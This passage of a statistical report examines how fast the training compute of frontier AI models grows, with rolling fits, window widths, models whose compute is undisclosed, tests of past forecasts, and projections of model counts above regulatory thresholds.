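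The estimate also depends on where the window ends. A fit that stops in December 2024 gives growth of 4.5x a year, a doubling every 5.6 months, and adding the four models from 2025 raises it to 4.8x. Two of those four are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Without these two, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet enters the top five, and growth since 2020 is 4.4x a year (own calculations). Including one company's two models therefore moves the estimate from near the middle to near the top of the 4x to 5x range that Epoch AI recommended in 2024.

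### Rolling fits

A rolling fit is meant to show how the growth rate changes. An analyst fits a line to the models inside a window of fixed width, such as two years, then moves the window forward by a month or a year and fits the line again. The slopes form a series of growth rates that can be plotted over time.

The next table does this for the 42 language models, moving a two-year window by one year at a time (own calculations).

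| Window | Models | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | 15 | 4.0x (2.2x to 7.4x) | 6.0 |
| 2021–2022 | 16 | 6.6x (3.6x to 12x) | 4.4 |
| 2022–2023 | 14 | 4.2x (2.2x to 7.9x) | 5.8 |
| 2023–2024 | 17 | 3.1x (1.6x to 5.9x) | 7.4 |
| 2024 to July 2025 | 13 | 10.9x (5.8x to 21x) | 3.5 |

A single straight line explains 91% of the variation in the data, although the central estimates alone could look like a boom in 2021–2022, a long slowdown and then a dramatic acceleration. The first four intervals all include the long-run rate of 4.8x.

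The last one does not, which is weak evidence that growth sped up. With five independent 90% intervals, at least one would miss the true rate about 40% of the time. The last window is also shorter than the others and depends on very few models. Its growth rate falls from 10.9x to 4.3x if Grok 3 and Grok 4 are removed and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fills the open place (own calculations).

The intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. But four of the six models from 2022 are PaLM and three models derived from it.

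Neighbouring values in a rolling series share most of their data, which makes the series look smoother than the evidence justifies. If models are spread evenly over time, the slopes from two-year windows one month apart have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.63 at three months apart and 0.28 at six. A steady rise in the slope over several months can therefore come from one or two new models that stay in every window.

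After twelve months, the correlation is negative, at −0.25. The models that both windows share are in the later half of the first window and the earlier half of the second, so a random deviation in one of them pushes the two slopes in opposite directions. Suppose growth is 5x a year and a window holds 16 models, one of which used ten times as much compute as the trend. The fitted growth rate is 7.7x a year when this model is at the end of the window and 3.2x when it is at the beginning (own calculations). On a chart, this looks like a surge followed by a slump, although the only cause is one large training run.

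The last two rows of the table show a similar effect. Models from 2024 used on average about a quarter less compute than the long-run line predicts, which flattened the fit for 2023–2024 and steepened the one that starts in 2024 (own calculation).

### How wide the window has to be

Wider windows reduce these swings but make any real change in growth harder to detect. The table below shows the 90% interval that the standard-error formula gives around a true growth rate of 5x a year. The middle column assumes seven models a year and the scatter of Epoch AI's 2024 sample of frontier models, about 0.7 OOM. The right column assumes eight models a year and the scatter of the top-five language models since 2020, only 0.33 OOM. All figures are this report's calculations.

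| Width of the window | Frontier models since 2010 | Top-five language models since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3x to 19x | 2.9x to 8.6x |
| 3 years | 2.5x to 10x | 3.7x to 6.8x |
| 4 years | 3.2x to 7.9x | 4.1x to 6.1x |
| 6 years | 3.9x to 6.4x | 4.5x to 5.6x |

Epoch AI's published interval for the top ten language models after the 2020 break, a period of almost four years, was 3.1x to 7.3x, which fits the middle column well. Intervals for the top five models are narrower partly because the stricter rule keeps only models close to the top, which can't differ as much from each other.

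Detecting a change in growth is harder than estimating a rate, because the difference between two rates includes the uncertainty of both. Suppose an analyst compares two adjacent windows and wants an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown from 5x to 3x a year, using a 90% interval for the difference. Each window must be about three and a half years long if the data scatter as much as the top-five language models, and more than six years if they scatter as much as the older frontier sample. Splitting the data from January 2020 to July 2025 in half gives windows of about two years and nine months. At the same standard, the smallest changes from 5x that the analyst could detect are a fall to about 2.4x or a rise to about 10x (own calculations).

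The next slowdown could take years to detect from compute estimates alone. Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, doubling about every two years. It expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If training times stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to 3.6x a year, a doubling every 6.5 months. Even with seven years of earlier data for comparison, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require almost four more years of new models (own calculations). Direct reports of training times would show the change much sooner.

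### Models without a compute figure

These calculations assume that the models with known compute are a fair sample, which is least likely to be true for the latest years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, but only 44 had a compute estimate. Epoch AI thinks the largest models at any given time are probably publicly known, but even a known model cannot be plotted without a compute estimate.

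Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes several whose training compute Epoch could not estimate, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because of their test scores and their developers' computing resources. They are useless for a regression because "more than 10²⁵" could mean a value on the trend or only a fraction of it.

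The direction of the resulting bias depends on how much compute these models used. The next table shows growth rates after adding four hypothetical undisclosed models from mid-2025 to the 42 known ones. The trend value for mid-2025 is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without the added models, the fitted growth rates are 4.8x a year since 2020 and 10.9x a year since 2024. All figures are this report's own calculations, and the table gives doubling times in brackets.

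| Compute of the four missing models | Growth a year since 2020 | Growth a year since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the trend | 5.2x (5.0 months) | 14x (3.2 months) |
| On the trend | 4.8x (5.3 months) | 7.7x (4.1 months) |
| A third of the trend | 4.4x (5.6 months) | 4.2x (5.8 months) |

The estimate of growth since 2020 holds under all three assumptions, but the data since 2024 are consistent with almost any growth rate. The apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore result from which companies disclosed enough for an estimate.

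There are arguments for both directions. Large developers have commercial reasons to keep their biggest runs secret, and if they do, estimates based on the known models are too low. The top-five rule makes this worse, because a smaller model can enter the top five when a large one is missing. Suppose the only new models with known compute were five from mid-2026, each trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. All five would enter the top five at release, and estimated growth since 2020 would fall from 4.8x to 3.8x a year (own calculation), even if much larger undisclosed runs had continued the true trend.

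On the other hand, a flagship model with undisclosed training compute may not have set a record. The clearest example is GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If other companies, like OpenAI, shifted resources towards post-training, estimates based on the largest known models of early 2025 overstate recent growth. This bias may be temporary, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it could scale post-training productively.

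Missing training compute figures can be estimated from test scores, but these estimates can be too high. Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the method overestimates compute for newer, more efficient models. It also didn't use the method for reasoning models like o1, which use extra compute when answering and may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest.

When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates it lists were too high, the worst by a factor of 4.6. Six of the 42 language models have compute figures inferred this way, and all six were released between November 2023 and August 2024. If all six figures were too high by a factor of 2.2, correcting them would lower estimated growth since 2020 from 4.8x to 4.5x a year.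 But it would raise estimated growth since 2024 from 10.9x to about 18x a year, because five of the six models are at the beginning of that shorter window (own calculations).

Even the known figures for 2025 differ between lists. GPT-4.5 is listed at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the list of notable models, but at 6.4 × 10²⁵, less than a third as much, in the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 is listed at 3.5 × 10²⁶ in the first and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in the second. Using the second list's values for both models lowers estimated growth since 2020 from 4.8x to 4.7x, and since 2024 from 10.9x to 9.1x (own calculations).

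A developer's total computing capacity provides an indirect check on growth without requiring the compute of any single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1x a year, a doubling every 5.9 months (own calculation). This growth makes a collapse in the growth of training runs less plausible, because OpenAI had the hardware for much larger runs. It doesn't establish that training runs grew at the same rate, since the chips also serve users and run experiments, and OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5 while its capacity was still growing.

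## How the estimated rates fared against later models

Most published growth rates are now old enough to test against models released since the data was collected. The most accurate is the 4.4x a year that Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 for all models since 2010. For the largest training runs, OpenAI's 2018 estimate of 11.5x a year was far too high, as Lyzhov had already found by 2021, and the 2022 study's 2.3x for large-scale models was far too low.

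### Cross-validation is not a forecast

The 10-fold cross-validation in Epoch AI's 2024 article also predicts models left out of the fit. But if the ten groups are random, most of the held-out models fall between earlier and later models used in the fit. The prediction for a 2019 model, for example, draws on models from 2018 and 2020, whereas a forecast can draw only on earlier models. Random groups therefore test how well a curve estimates compute within the period covered by the data, and a curve that does this well can still be badly wrong about the future.

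For the top ten language models, Epoch AI's straight line missed held-out models by a typical factor of 5.2 and its kinked line by a similar 4.4. But the straight line grows 10.0x a year and the kinked line 5.0x, so after five years their forecasts differ by a further factor of 30 (own calculations). Later models were closer to the slower, kinked line.

In its 2025 report on model counts, Epoch AI tested its projection by fitting it separately to data up to 2019 and up to 2022, then predicting how many new notable models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 8.5 models with the 2019 cutoff and 5 with the 2022 cutoff. For this test, Epoch AI extended the average trend in training compute. The published projection instead derives compute from investment, chip prices and training time, and the test doesn't cover those steps.

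### Predictions from GPT-3

Epoch AI's 2024 article checks its recommended range of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020). The range predicts 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI had derived the range from data that included both models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fairer test projects forward using only models released before June 2020. Up to then, compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models (a doubling every 7.2 months) and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Epoch AI called the resulting projection "significantly more uncertain" but still reasonably consistent with the two later models.

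The table extends the test to other early rates and to xAI's Grok 4. All predictions are in FLOP, start from GPT-3, and are this report's calculations.

| Growth a year | Models behind the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Large-scale, 2016 to February 2022 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2x | Notable, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
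| 4.4x | All in the 2022 study, 2010 to February 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 6.9x | Frontier, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 11.5x | OpenAI's selection, 2012 to 2017 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| | *Epoch AI's estimate* | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The rate of 4.4x is within about 20% of all three estimates. However, the 2022 study split the models into two groups, and a reader forecasting the largest runs would have used its separate rate for large-scale models. That rate would have underestimated Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 24, a much worse forecast than one made without the split.

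The frontier rate of 6.9x surprisingly did worse than the notable rate of 3.2x, even though all three targets were among the largest models of their time. Frontier growth probably slowed around 2018, and the top-ten rule had made the early part of that trend steeper because every model qualified at first.

The 90% confidence intervals were 2.7x to 3.8x a year for notable models and 5.9x to 8.0x for frontier models. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 4.2x a year (own calculation), which falls between the two intervals. Both intervals describe how precisely the data determine the trend up to 2020, so they don't account for the change in growth afterwards.

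GPT-3 was a fortunate starting point for extrapolation. If AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, as OpenAI estimated, then growth of 4x to 5x a year from that model predicts 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4, which is at least 14 times too high. Using Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero instead makes the prediction at least five times too low (own calculations).

The compute estimates for the later models are uncertain too. If GPT-4 used a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, growth since GPT-3 was 3.0x a year, and if it used three times the estimate, growth was 6.6x. The same error for Grok 4 gives a narrower range, 3.4x to 5.3x, because it is spread over five years instead of three (own calculations). Comparison with a single model can therefore rule out a rate like 11.5x a year but can't distinguish 4x from 5x.

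Grok 4 is the only one of the three that appeared after Epoch AI recommended the 4x to 5x range. Starting from Gemini Ultra, growth at these rates would give 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which Grok 4 fits. The same test would have failed seven months earlier. The prediction for December 2024 was at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (own calculations), but the largest 2024 model in the database was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

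### The trend and the next model

Runs this far from the prediction are normal even when the growth rate is right. A confidence interval covers only the fitted line, whereas a prediction interval covers one new model, which will have its own distance from that line. The half-widths, in orders of magnitude, are

for the line: m · σ · √h

for a new model: m · σ · √(1 + h)

Here σ is the scatter around the line, m is the multiplier for the confidence level (1.68 for a 90% interval with 42 models), and h is the leverage from the AlphaGo section, calculated for the future date. With more data, h and the first interval shrink towards zero, but the second interval can't fall below m · σ. For the top-five language models since 2020, whose scatter is 0.33 OOM, the 90% range would extend by a factor of 3.5 in each direction even if the trend were known perfectly.

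The next table applies the formulas to the 42 language models from the previous section, whose training compute grew 4.8x a year. All figures are in FLOP and were calculated for this report.

| Date | Fitted line | 90% interval for the line | 90% interval for a new top-five model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.9 × 10²⁶ |
| October 2026 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ to 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
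| December 2028 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ to 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 9.5 × 10²⁷ to 2.0 × 10²⁹ |

Grok 4's training compute is far outside the confidence interval for the trend line but inside the prediction interval for a new model. It was a record, and records usually lie above the line. If eight top-five models appear in a year, the largest will on average be about three times above the line (own calculation), and Grok 4 was 2.8 times above it.

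A larger training run than Grok 4's has since been reported. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, quotes New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷ FLOP.

The known hardware details make this plausible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 H100s. 100,000 of the newer Blackwell chips would meet that minimum if each provided twice the compute of an H100.

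If GPT-6 Astra is dated to mid-October 2026, when the New York Times published the figure, the record had only doubled in the fifteen months since Grok 4. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4 would have given 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fitted line gives 1.4 × 10²⁷, much closer to the reported figure, because it doesn't start from Grok 4, which was well above the trend. Measured from GPT-3, growth was about 3.5x a year (a doubling every 6.6 months), or 3.8x if the model is dated to June instead (own calculations).

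The largest training run of a year should be well above the trend line, but GPT-6 Astra is slightly below it. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, though other developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute.

### Small differences over three and a half years

A forecast depends on both the growth rate and the starting level, and it is easy to pay too much attention to the growth rate. The table shows training compute in FLOP, projected to the end of 2028 from three starting points (own calculations).

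| Starting point | 4x a year | 5x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Fitted line, 1.8 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | 9.5 × 10²⁸ |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 10²⁷ in October 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 × 10²⁸ |

Forecasts using the ends of Epoch AI's current interval, 4x and 6x a year, differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of four after three and a half years. Starting from the fitted line instead of Grok 4 lowers every forecast by a factor of 2.8, which is more than the difference between the 4x and 5x forecasts. The second row projects a typical top-five model, while the other two rows assume that future record-setting models will be as far from the trend as the model they start from.

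### Extending the 2018 trend until it broke

Lohn and Musser argued that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had estimated, and asked when the largest training run would become unaffordable. They calculated a cost of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), using Google's advertised cloud prices and assuming its chips ran at full speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train. They knew this estimate was too low, and chose it to avoid exaggerating the problem.

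On the trend line, training a model at the end of 2021 would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. By October 2022 the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion). In June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

Cheaper chips hardly change the date when the cost of the largest training run passes GDP. That date is November 2026 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, and May 2027 if it doubles every two years. With doubling every two years, the cost of the largest run doubles every 4.0 months, compared with every 3.4 months if compute per dollar doesn't improve (own calculation).

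Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. The trend had in fact already broken. They describe it as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own figures the trend line predicted 20,000 petaFLOPS-days for the day of GPT-3's release, and the model used about 3,600. GPT-4, released fifteen months after the end of 2021, used about a quarter of the compute that the line predicted for that date (own calculation).

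The argument shows that a rate must fall eventually, but not when or how far. If compute grows 5x a year from GPT-3, the same prices and GDP assumptions put the crossing in about 2030, or 2033 if compute per dollar doubles every two years (own calculations). So growth of 5x a year can't last indefinitely either, though it has already lasted longer than the paper's warning of an impending slowdown might have suggested.

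### How many models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP

Regulators need to forecast a whole population of models. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They ran the following simulation 1,000 times and took the 5th and 95th percentiles:

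1. Project the total compute used for AI. The median growth rate is 4.1x a year, a weighted average of a 3.4x forecast (a doubling every 6.8 months), which gets three-quarters of the weight, and the 6.3x at which total training compute grew from 2017 to 2023. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to the rate.
2. Assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.
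3. Draw the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest run, between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the rest among size classes. Models ten times larger receive roughly ten times as much compute in total, with some random variation.
5. Fill each size class with models until its compute is used up, and count those above the threshold.

This includes uncertainty about growth in the final interval, which Lohn and Musser had no need to do. The size of the effect depends on how often each simulation draws a growth rate, which is unclear from the description. If each simulation draws one rate and keeps it, total compute after four years varies by a factor of about 5 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If it draws a new rate every year, high and low years partly cancel out and the factor is only 2.2 (own calculations).

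The growth rate affects the count less than the largest run's share of compute does. Giving the two growth estimates equal weight raises the median rate from 4.1x to about 4.9x and the median count from 165 to 195. In Kumar and Manning's example, each tenfold size class has room for about 56 average models if the largest run takes 5% of the compute, but only about 5 if it takes half.

Some of the other robustness checks are hard to use. The appendix tables for a higher training share and for a different division among size classes contain identical numbers, so at least one table must be wrong.

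Kumar and Manning also compared the simulation with actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside its 90% interval. But they had chosen the parameters using data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not an out-of-sample test. In four of the twelve fixed-threshold comparisons, the simulation predicted zero models with no uncertainty, and there were none. The comparison for 2024 is a better test, although they set that year's largest run to its known value. The simulation gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (18 to 27), and Epoch AI had found 24.

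The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models above the threshold, with an interval of 32 to 64. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33. Another six months at the same pace would have brought the total to about 42 (own calculation), close to the median. The count is uncertain, however, because eight of the 33 have no compute figure and Epoch AI names 22 further models that might also be above the threshold.

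The forecast was that 7 models (3 to 11) would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025. By July, three or four had done so according to Epoch AI's figures, depending on which of its two estimates for GPT-4.5 is right. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the lower threshold (51 to 119) and 24 above the higher one (12 to 38), which can only be tested with a newer list.

Epoch AI's own projection, published five weeks later and based on the same database, has a median of about 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning expected 47, with a 90% interval of 27 to 81, so Epoch AI's median is near the top of their range. Epoch AI assumed that the compute of the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year (a doubling every 5.5 months), and it modelled the number of models directly instead of dividing up a total.
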